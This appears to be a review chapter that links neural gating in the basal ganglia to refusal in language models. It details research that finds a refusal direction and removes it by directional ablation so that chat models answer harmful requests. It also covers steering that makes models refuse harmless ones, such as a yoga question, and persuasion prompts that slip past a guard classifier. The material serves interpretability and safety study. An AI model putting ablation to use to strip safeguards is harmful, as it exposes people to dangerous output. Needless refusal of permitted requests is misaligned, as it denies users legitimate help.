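Here *c* is the tonic level, the output when no action has any salience. Unlike *g* in the general formula for a gate, *e* is 1 when the gate is open. The robot multiplied each motor vector by its *e*, added up the results and sent the total to its motors.

In the robot, *c* was 0.169, but 0.2 makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose an action calls for wheel speeds of 0.8 and 0.4, which would drive the robot along a curve.

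| Output *y* | *y*/*c* | Gating signal *e* | Wheel speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

At the tonic level of output, the action is fully blocked, and raising the output further has no effect. Below that level, the gate changes the strength of the action but not its form. At *y* = 0.05, both wheels turn at three quarters of the requested speed. The ratio of their speeds is still two to one, so the robot follows the same curve more slowly.

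That holds only while the other gates are shut. Suppose a second action calls for speeds of 0 and 0.6, and its gate is half open while the first action's gate is fully open. The combined speeds are 0.8 and 0.7, so the robot drives almost straight ahead, which neither action called for. Prescott and colleagues call this distortion.

They varied a parameter that stands for dopamine and found both effects. At low levels, the gates opened only partly, and the robot moved slowly or not at all. Stronger salience partly relieved this, much as a very striking stimulus can make an otherwise motionless animal move. At high levels, the gates also let losing actions through, and the robot's movements became mixtures of different actions. At intermediate levels, the robot completed its task in all 30 trials.

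Multiplication is an assumption of the model, though it has some support. Prescott and colleagues cite anatomical evidence that nigral fibres end on or near the cell bodies of collicular neurons, where theorists expect inhibition to scale a neuron's response. They also cite an experiment that activated nigral neurons whose firing tracked a rat's licking. The rat stopped licking but went on blinking and moving its whiskers, as expected if the channels are separate. The robot shows that a circuit of this kind can select actions if the salience weights are set sensibly, which the researchers did by hand.

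### Does the output only permit?

Humphries, a co-author of the robot study, has since questioned two parts of the standard picture. He starts from a shortage of neurons in the mouse nigra, where each neuron has to influence between 13 and 154 target neurons. A neuron that could only be on or off would convey just one bit.

Humphries describes the output with the equation **Da** = **f**. The vector **a** lists the firing rates of the output neurons, the matrix **D** holds the strengths of their connections, and **f** is the inhibition that arrives at each target. In an illustrative example that leaves out the minus signs for inhibition, two output neurons each fire at 30 spikes per second. They connect to one target with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1, and to another with 0.4 and 0.4, so the first target receives 18 units of inhibition and the second 24. Uniform firing produces uniform inhibition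 only if the strengths add up to the same total at every target. He considers this unlikely, because development and learning shape the connections that each output neuron makes, not the total that each target receives.

This is a good objection to one uniform "off" signal, but it doesn't rule out a gate. The targets need only enough inhibition to keep them from acting, and the gating formula could give each channel its own *c*.

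In his second argument, Humphries notes that output neurons often fire faster during behaviour, and proposes that rises and falls together set "dynamic weights", which shape the pattern of inhibition across the targets. With three states (up, down and unchanged) instead of two, 100 output neurons have more than 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible combinations instead of about 10³⁰. In his simulation, five output neurons influenced a 200-unit patch of cortex through the thalamus. Changing only the basal ganglia output changed the course of the cortical activity. Since the course of activity in motor cortex corresponds to particular arm movements, the output could help to specify a movement as well as permit it.

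No one knows whether real brains work like this. Humphries says his proposal leaves open whether the basal ganglia select an action or specify its details. Testing the proposal would require stimulating small groups of nigral fibres separately to see whether they produce different cortical states, but existing experiments stimulate the fibres all together.

Increased firing can be compatible with selection. Redgrave and colleagues proposed in 1999 that output rises in the channels of losing actions. One of Humphries's own simulations also uses increased firing to suppress losing actions. In it, 40 output neurons control a grid of 400 gaze targets, and each neuron inhibits one row or one column. When the neurons for one row and one column pause, the target where they cross is released, but a rival target in the same column can also get through. Faster firing by the neuron for the rival's row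 suppresses that rival.

#### Two pathways active at once

In the classic account, direct-pathway activity starts movement and indirect-pathway activity prevents it. *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* reviews stimulation experiments that agree with this account. But when Cui and colleagues recorded from both pathways while animals pressed a key, the two became active together, up to half a second before the movement.

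*Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* gives the usual explanation, that the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway holds back its rivals. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* offers another, that the balance between the two pathways determines whether an action goes ahead. Single cortical fibres contact striatal neurons in both pathways, so both should fire for the same action. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the active indirect-pathway neurons belong to the chosen action or to its rivals.

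The joint activity also doesn't last. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* describes mice that learned to press a lever four times in a row. Neurons in both pathways fired at the start and end of the sequence. In between, some direct-pathway neurons stayed active, while some indirect-pathway neurons became less active.

In monkeys, more than 80% of striatal neurons project to both pathways, so the two are not anatomically distinct. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) built a model with this overlap in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*. They fitted it to anatomy and to recordings at rest, without assuming that the circuit selects anything, and it still selected actions. Selection relied on focused inhibition from the striatum combined with broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and on inhibition within the striatum. The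 simple picture of one "go" and one "no-go" pathway is therefore in doubt, but selection by disinhibition can work without separate pathways.

#### Vigour and urgency

The most serious challenge to the gate account is that the basal ganglia may mainly control how an animal moves, and only secondarily which action it takes. In *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, Báez-Cordero, Ortega-Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded from the nigra of rats that first ran a distance of metres and later made forelimb movements of 3 to 10 centimetres. Firing followed position and velocity in both tasks, and its range adjusted to the scale of the movement. A gate that opens by degrees could explain the link with speed, but wouldn't obviously explain the link with position.

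Urgency, or how readily an animal commits to an action, can also be part of selection. In Girard and colleagues' model, input from two nuclei of the thalamus changed how responsive the selection was, which could shift an animal between fast and careful choices.

*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reports results much harder to reconcile with a gate. Mice learned to reach through a slit for a drop of water. Overall nigral activity rose during the reach, and silencing the nigra with light, which should have released movement, suppressed reaching. Silencing it more mildly and widely with a drug left the mice as successful as before, but their movements became slower and shorter, so they needed more attempts. They evidently still chose to reach. Activating the nigra made reaches faster. Even a 12.5-millisecond interruption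 of nigral firing could stop a reach under way, and a burst of the same length sped up the paw and altered its path.

The rise in overall activity is the least troubling of these results, because a gate that releases one movement and holds back many others would produce it. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, had already found such a pattern in single neurons. They recorded 646 nigral neurons in mice reaching for food pellets. Of these neurons, 72% slowed or paused in at least one phase of the task, and 88% fired faster in at least one phase. The same neuron often paused for one movement and fired faster for another. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the pauses occurred twice.

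Falasconi and colleagues also activated the nigra just after a signal to press a lever. The mice pressed later, and the longer the nigral firing stayed high, the longer the delay. When a mouse pressed despite the stimulation, neurons that normally paused for a press still paused. In a few cases the researchers recorded a nigral neuron together with a midbrain neuron that it inhibited, and the midbrain neuron fired faster while the nigral neuron paused. They suggest that the pause allows excitation from elsewhere, including the cortex, to take effect.

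Ruan and Yin reply that such pairs are rare. They also point out that activity in the nigra and its targets begins to change at about the same time before a movement, whereas the nigra should change first if it releases its targets. This second objection is weak because the inhibition in one recorded pair took effect within two milliseconds, a delay that would be very hard to detect among onset times that vary over hundreds of milliseconds.

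The conflict over stimulation is more serious. Activating the nigra delayed lever presses in one laboratory and sped up reaching in the other. Differences in the neurons activated and the tasks used may explain part of the disagreement. Gating can also explain why silencing the whole nigra stops a reach, because opening every gate at once lets rival movements interfere, as they did in the robot at high dopamine levels. But the gating formula cannot explain why reaching speeds up when nigral output rises, because a larger *y* can only lower *e*.

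Ruan and Yin suggest that nigral firing stabilises a motor command as it builds up, so that more firing lets the command build faster, though they call this speculative. They also can't rule out that nigral neurons inhibit other inhibitory neurons in their target areas, in which case more nigral firing would release movement and the gate would have one more step. Disinhibition explains saccades and orienting well, but its role in skilled reaching is still unsettled.

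### What makes a gate disinhibitory

Five features distinguish a disinhibitory gate from other ways of controlling action, whether in a brain or in a language model.

The gate is closed by default, so no action occurs without a signal to open it. Destroying the inhibitory neurons releases unwanted actions, as in the rats that bit whatever touched their whiskers. The animal stops moving when it loses the signal that silences those neurons. If the gate were open by default, losing the signal that operates it would let every action through.

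The gate opens by active release, meaning that something suppresses the inhibition. An action would look similar from outside if its drive had outgrown a constant inhibition, so researchers have to record the inhibitory neurons and check that they fall silent.

The basal ganglia have separate channels, so one action can go ahead while the others stay blocked. Omnipause neurons lack such channels, since their pause permits a saccade in any direction.

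The gate multiplies the strength of a command. Suppose two commands have strengths of 2 and 5. Subtracting 3 stops the weaker command but lets the stronger one through at a strength of 2, whereas multiplying by zero stops both. Multiplication also means that opening the gate produces no action without a command. To test whether the gate multiplies, an experimenter has to hold it fixed while strengthening the command, because in the basal ganglia a more salient command also helps to open its own gate.

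Finally, the content of the action comes from outside the gate. The same release should produce different movements when the input differs, as the rat's turn followed the position of the touch. If changing the gate's signal alters the form of the movement while the other inputs stay the same, the signal helps specify the action. The altered paw paths that Ruan and Yin observed are the best evidence so far that basal ganglia output helps specify actions.

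## A single direction that switches refusal on and off

Neuroscientists study the gate in the basal ganglia by silencing or stimulating the nigra. Researchers can do something similar in a language model, but much more precisely, because they can read and change every activation. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in activation space that controls refusal. Removing it made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The idea of a refusal direction comes from this experiment, which is also the main evidence that refusal passes the test of control.

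### Finding the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected activations on 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as describing two benefits of going to college. At every layer *l* and every post-instruction token *i*, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

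$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here **μ** is the harmful average and **ν** is the harmless one. The vector **r** points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

The subtraction gives one candidate vector for every pair of layer and token. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind. Among those that met three conditions, they kept the one whose removal made refusal least likely. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where it might only raise the score of the word "I",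 which opens many refusals.

Write **r̂** for the chosen vector scaled to length one. The product **r̂**ᵀ**x** then measures how far an activation **x** lies along the direction. The two interventions are

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r} \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} \quad \text{(directional ablation)}$$

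An example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows what they do. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then **r** is (3, 4), its length is 5, and **r̂** is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that one harmful prompt has activation (5, 4) and one harmless prompt has activation (2, 1).

| Intervention | Harmful prompt | Position along **r̂** | Harmless prompt | Position along **r̂** |
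|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | 6.2 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering (add **r**) | (8, 8) | 11.2 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Steering (subtract **r**) | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| Directional ablation | (1.28, −0.96) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Adding **r** moves the harmless prompt to 7, close to where harmful prompts normally lie. Ablation sets both prompts to zero but leaves the rest of each vector unchanged, so the model can still distinguish them by their remaining components. Subtracting **r** also lowers the harmful prompt's value, but it moves the harmless one to −3, well outside the normal range.

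### Removing it and adding it

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen vector on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to find it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%. Some of the remaining safe replies were attempts to answer, such as Gemma 7B's response to a request for a bomb tutorial, which was roughly a recipe for a bath bomb.

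With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B no longer used "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" to refuse, but it could still write that sentence when a user asked it to repeat it. The ablation therefore doesn't simply block the words that models use to refuse, and a learned opening phrase is not the whole explanation for refusal.

In the other half of the experiment, Arditi and colleagues added **r** while the models processed 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B had listed the benefits of yoga before, but with **r** added it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that the poses can strain the body. It also refused to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be illegal and unethical.

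Adding the vector affected some models more than others. On the validation prompts, it raised the log-odds of a refusal opening to an average of 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, barely better than even odds. The Llama-3 70B direction only just met the condition for selection, so it is much better evidence that refusal depends on the signal than that the signal is enough to produce refusal.

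### What the switch establishes

Arditi and colleagues chose each vector because it worked on the validation prompts, so its success there proves little. Its success on new prompts is stronger evidence, because a vector that had merely fitted the validation set would have failed on them. But the search could only show that such a direction exists, which is how they describe the result. Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones of directions that control refusal.

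#### Removal at every layer

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer but removed its direction at every layer and token position. The removal therefore shows that refusal depends on the direction somewhere in the network, but not whether one component uses it or dozens do.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that attach a speech encoder to a text model. They ablated the refusal direction at only one layer at a time, using a direction fitted at that layer, and measured the margin by which the first word of the reply favours refusal over compliance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablation at layer 16 alone took the margin from 6.85 to −0.25 and turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers. Ablating random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 and produced no harmful answers.

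In DeSTA2.5, which is built on Llama-3.1, a similar ablation lowered the margin by 6.0 but produced no harmful answers. This model started with a margin of about 8.2, so its first word probably still favoured refusal after the ablation, although Foo and Lee took the two measurements in separate runs. If so, the signal affected refusal in the same way in both models, but DeSTA2.5 needed a larger change to stop refusing. Experiments that report only first-word scores can also mislead, because a large change in the score may leave the reply unchanged.

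#### Harmful prompts differ in more than being refused

Requests for help with crimes differ from requests for a Memorial Day speech in topic, tone and vocabulary, as well as in whether the model refuses them, and the direction can reflect any of these differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Foo and Lee measured how much the choice of prompts matters. Their harmful prompts were naturally worded commands, while their harmless ones came from templates about the same subjects. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect of ablation at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Much of the original effect may therefore reflect the form of the prompts. XSTest's harmless prompts also resemble unsafe ones, so the new comparison may have cancelled out the effect of alarming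 vocabulary as well. The remaining effect was still far larger than that of random directions, which again left the margin unchanged.

Topic is probably a smaller problem. Joad and colleagues labelled the topics of the prompts they used to derive their refusal directions and found that every category of refusal covered many topics.

Base models give better evidence of what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The base models' activations also lined up with the direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. Since the direction is present before a model learns to refuse, it is very unlikely to have begun as a refusal signal. Post-training may have connected an existing representation of harm, or of something that accompanies harm, to refusal. Gemma's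 replies fit this reading, since the steered model described yoga as dangerous when it declined to discuss it. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Gemma has learned to mention danger whenever it refuses. Later experiments separate a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

#### A lever need not be the mechanism

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) use tasks unrelated to refusal to show that a signal can control an output even when the model doesn't normally use that signal to produce it. They trained a model to track the state of a simple puzzle, then changed the state stored in its activations without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. This is good evidence that they changed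 a variable the model computes with, because later steps used the new value correctly.

They then tested ordinary steering vectors, one for putting verbs into the past tense and one for translating English into Spanish. Both worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in activation when the model does the task by itself. When shortened to that typical length, they did almost nothing. At full length, they pushed the model towards the right output without recreating its usual internal state.

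Arditi and colleagues' vector does better in this respect. Its length is the distance between the two averages, so adding it once moves an activation by a realistic amount. But they measured that distance at a single post-instruction token and added the vector at every position, including the words of the user's request, where the shift may not be realistic.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) supports these findings with a more restrained experiment on eight models in which text inserted at the end of a prompt had made refusal more common. While each model read the prompt, the researchers pushed its activity along the refusal direction at only two token positions, by one and a half times the average shift they had measured in that model. Pushing against refusal undid between 41 and 92% of the rise, and pushing towards it on the original prompts produced new refusals. A push half as large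 always had a smaller effect in the same direction, and pushes of equal size in random directions had little effect. Refusal therefore responds to this signal at close to its natural strength, though in some models more than half of the rise remained.

*What Drives Representation Steering?*, by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), traces how refusal vectors take effect after they are added to a model. The researchers obtained vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by averaging, by training on example replies, and by training on preferred and rejected replies. The vectors were not very similar (their cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.42), but the sets of connections through which they took effect overlapped by about 90%. A set identified with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while random sets of twice the size carried less than a tenth of it.

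This convergence suggests that the different vectors activate existing mechanisms in the model. The vectors also mostly left the model's reading of the prompt unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues froze where each attention head attends, steering lost only 9% of its effect, but when they froze the information the heads pass on, it lost 64%. However, they traced how steering spreads through a model, and an unsteered model could refuse through other connections. All three vectors were also added at the same layer and produced the same kind of reply, which alone would make some overlap likely.

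There is good evidence that one direction strongly influences refusal, but weaker evidence that it is a dedicated refusal signal.

### Side effects

Removing a separable gate should leave the model's other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues checked this with standard benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). These are some of the scores before and after removal:

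| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

Scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than 1% on average, with Qwen 7B the clearest exception. Results in newer models are similar. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that removing either the refusal direction or a random one changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

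These small losses should be interpreted with care, because Arditi and colleagues had selected directions whose removal barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. When Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer models, most candidate directions had excessive side effects in many of the models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family. Clean separation therefore depends on choosing the right direction among those that affect refusal. That is enough for the gate hypothesis, which needs only one cleanly separable signal to exist.

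#### The loss of truthfulness

TruthfulQA is the consistent exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. For example, when Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered model rejected the premise, while the altered model said there was no definitive proof and then suggested reasons for a cover-up. Correcting a premise isn't the same as refusing, but in both cases the model withholds what the user asked for. Perhaps both behaviours use the same signal, or perhaps the average difference happens to include something needed only for correcting premises.

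Wollschläger and colleagues' results partly support both explanations. They started from a random vector instead of an average, and used gradient descent to make it control refusal while changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the optimised direction reduced this loss by about 40% on average, ranging from 10% in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen2.5 14B. So part of the damage came from how researchers had estimated the direction rather than from the loss of refusal. The remaining damage may mean that refusing and correcting false premises share some machinery, though a better direction might remove that damage too.

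Capability benchmarks can also miss changes in attitude. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that models with the direction removed made more optimistic decisions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty.

#### Why amplifying refusal does more damage

Strengthening refusal can be much more harmful than removing it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) searched Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for sparse-autoencoder features that are active when it refuses. They picked the feature with the strongest effect on refusal and held it at a high value throughout each reply.

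| Feature value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower on the benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers rather than refusing more. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of it refusing a benchmark question. On MMLU, it became strongly biased toward option C. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score also fell, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

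O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, and the damage to general ability was similar or worse. One steered reply credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come more from forcing a feature to stay active than from a deep entanglement between refusal and general ability. Steering takes activations out of their natural range, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that it may also change any other features that overlap with the direction.

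Arditi and colleagues compared two ways of suppressing refusal by measuring the model's loss (how badly it predicts each next word) on replies it had written to harmless prompts before the intervention. Both interventions suppressed refusal about equally well. In Llama-3 8B, however, ablation raised the loss only from 0.195 to 0.213, whereas subtracting **r** raised it to 0.441. This matches the two-dimensional example, where ablation moved the harmless prompt a little and subtraction pushed it far out of range. Ablation is therefore the fairer test of whether refusal is separable.

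#### Reasoning models

The separation is less clean in models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed refusal directions from four of them, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. All four then complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value.

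Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability along a single direction. The direction may carry information that reasoning depends on. Alternatively, ablating it may introduce a small error at every token, and these errors may add up over a long chain of reasoning. If so, removing a random direction should do comparable damage, and the losses would not be evidence against a separate refusal signal.

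## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The refusal direction could track either harm or refusal, because the harmful requests used to find it are also the ones that models refuse. To distinguish the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also examines harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. If recognition of harm is separate from the refusal gate, the activations on these requests should contain one signal that tracks whether the request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model refuses.

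### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template. They chose these positions because models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. Both positions can draw on the whole request, so the model seemed to do more at the template tokens than take in the request.

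The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones served as reference groups. For each mismatched request, the researchers then measured which group its activation **h** was closer to. One version of the score uses cosine similarity, with **μ** as the centre of each group:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos\big(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

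A positive score puts the request nearer the refused harmful group. The mismatched requests changed sides between the two tokens:

| Request | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Nearer the harmful group | Nearer the answered group |
| Harmless, refused | Nearer the harmless group | Nearer the refused group |

Activations at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, whatever the model goes on to do, while those at the last template token group by whether the model refuses. The last instruction token was the only position Zhao and colleagues checked where, in every model, both the harmful requests that models accepted and the harmless ones they refused grouped by harmfulness. Alarming vocabulary probably doesn't explain this, because the harmless requests that models refuse tend to contain alarming words, and a signal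 for such words would have put them in the harmful group.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for the grouping at the template token. The model may still be sorting requests by harm at that point, and may answer a harmful request because it has by then misjudged it as harmless. The model would then have a single estimate of harm that changes between the two tokens, and no separate refusal signal. The researchers could not rule this out from recordings, so they also used steering.

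### The reply inversion experiment

The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between the two directions in Llama-3.1 8B is widest in the late layers, and proposes training that couples them. A small cosine shows that two signals are distinct, but not that they are independent, because a layer can take its input from one direction and write its output along another.

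Steering along either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot reveal what each one represents. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which "this is harmful" and "I refuse" lead to different words. They rewrote each request as a description ("User wants to make a cake") and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, since a harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a negative word. The researchers then steered the model and noted how its answer changed:

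| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

These are the typical answers, though individual replies vary. The pattern is good evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it would have pushed the model towards "Certainly", as adding the harmfulness direction did. Instead, it pushed the model towards "No", which is hard to reconcile with the single-estimate explanation.

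Zhao and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm mostly unchanged. On harmless requests the steered model mostly kept its original "No", but the refusal direction also promotes "No", so the answer would have been the same whether or not the judgement had changed. On the bomb request the answer changed from correct to incorrect. The model may still have represented the request as harmful while the steering overrode its choice of word, but the experiment measures the judgement only through that word.

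Readers of the work also objected that the steered model had not refused, because it answered the question with "No" instead of declining to answer. They said this cast doubt on whether the refusal direction controls refusal at all. The researchers replied that the prompt allows only two answers, and that the "refusal rate" they report for this experiment is the share of "No" answers. They called "refusal direction" mainly a functional name for something that makes the model output words that mean refusal, with the particular words depending on the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than declining to answer, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. Without the forced choice, they expected the steered model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes reply with something like "No".

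The objection matters because a gate is supposed to block answers, and "No" is an answer. A direction that only promoted negative words would be more like a learned opening phrase than a gate. Arditi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the direction does more than promote such words in ordinary conversation, but a test that forces the model to choose between two words can only show a change in which word it favours.

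Attempts to replicate the other half of the experiment, steering along the harmfulness direction, have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that this steering reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It reversed 23% of Llama-3.1 8B's answers in a first run, but in a second run, which included a random direction of equal size for comparison, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". The evidence that this direction changes a model's judgement of harm is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

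### Recognition without refusal

If a model recognises harm in requests that it still answers, a detector based on its harmfulness signal should catch them. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. The hardest cases were persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for granting it. On those that had succeeded against Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

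In about three quarters of these cases, Qwen2's activations still marked the request as harmful even though the model answered it, so the failure lay somewhere between recognition and refusal. In the remaining quarter, recognition may have failed too. Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed but the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same.

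Language models can also recognise that a harmless question is unanswerable and still try to answer it. For example, they often try to compute the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports that models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters represent answerability along a single direction, but fail to abstain because that signal is poorly aligned with the pathways for refusal.

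A detector's accuracy is better evidence that a model recognises harm when the test prompts differ in kind from those used to fit the detector. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that detect malicious requests from a model's activations. They scored above 98% on new prompts from the datasets they were fitted to, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets, apparently because they had learned superficial patterns. Latent Guard's results are stronger evidence because they cover several kinds of disguised prompt, but they don't show that the signal tracks harmfulness on all prompts.

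### How recognition and refusal develop in training

A model could learn about harm in pretraining and acquire a refusal signal only later. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3, whose developer, Ai2, has published checkpoints (copies of the model saved at many stages of training). For each of three collections of text (everyday stories, fables and short statements about conduct), Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the average on morally charged ones. The three resulting directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace.

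The moral subspace forms early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity with its final form is 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotates the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowers the cosine to 0.757, and it stays there through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

The base model has a much weaker precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to compare harmful with harmless requests in both models, and the two directions have a cosine of only 0.155. This is still higher than expected by chance, since unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.012, and random directions that follow the model's own pattern of variation rarely exceed 0.070. Measurement error doesn't explain the low cosine, because different halves of the prompt set gave almost identical directions.

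Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the difference, because the first figure measures stability within pretraining and the second measures change across post-training. The precursor is also stable over the last stage of pretraining, with a cosine of at least 0.93 with its own final form. Across post-training, the comparable figures are 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for refusal, which is still a wide gap. Part of it may arise because Reblitz-Richardson took the moral directions from the words of ordinary texts but the refusal direction from a template token, which a base model has had little training to use.

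A faint precursor can be compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model. Suppose the averages for the two groups of prompts lie 10 units apart in a base model. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.155 to the line between them, they are still 1.55 units apart, which is enough to separate the groups if individual prompts vary by much less than that along the direction. The chat model's refusal direction would then pick up a little of the base model's information about harm without being the base model's main signal for it.

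#### Harmfulness directions across OLMo checkpoints

Other researchers tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from random initial weights to the final chat model. They computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation, by comparing harmful prompts with everyday instructions. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along it than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

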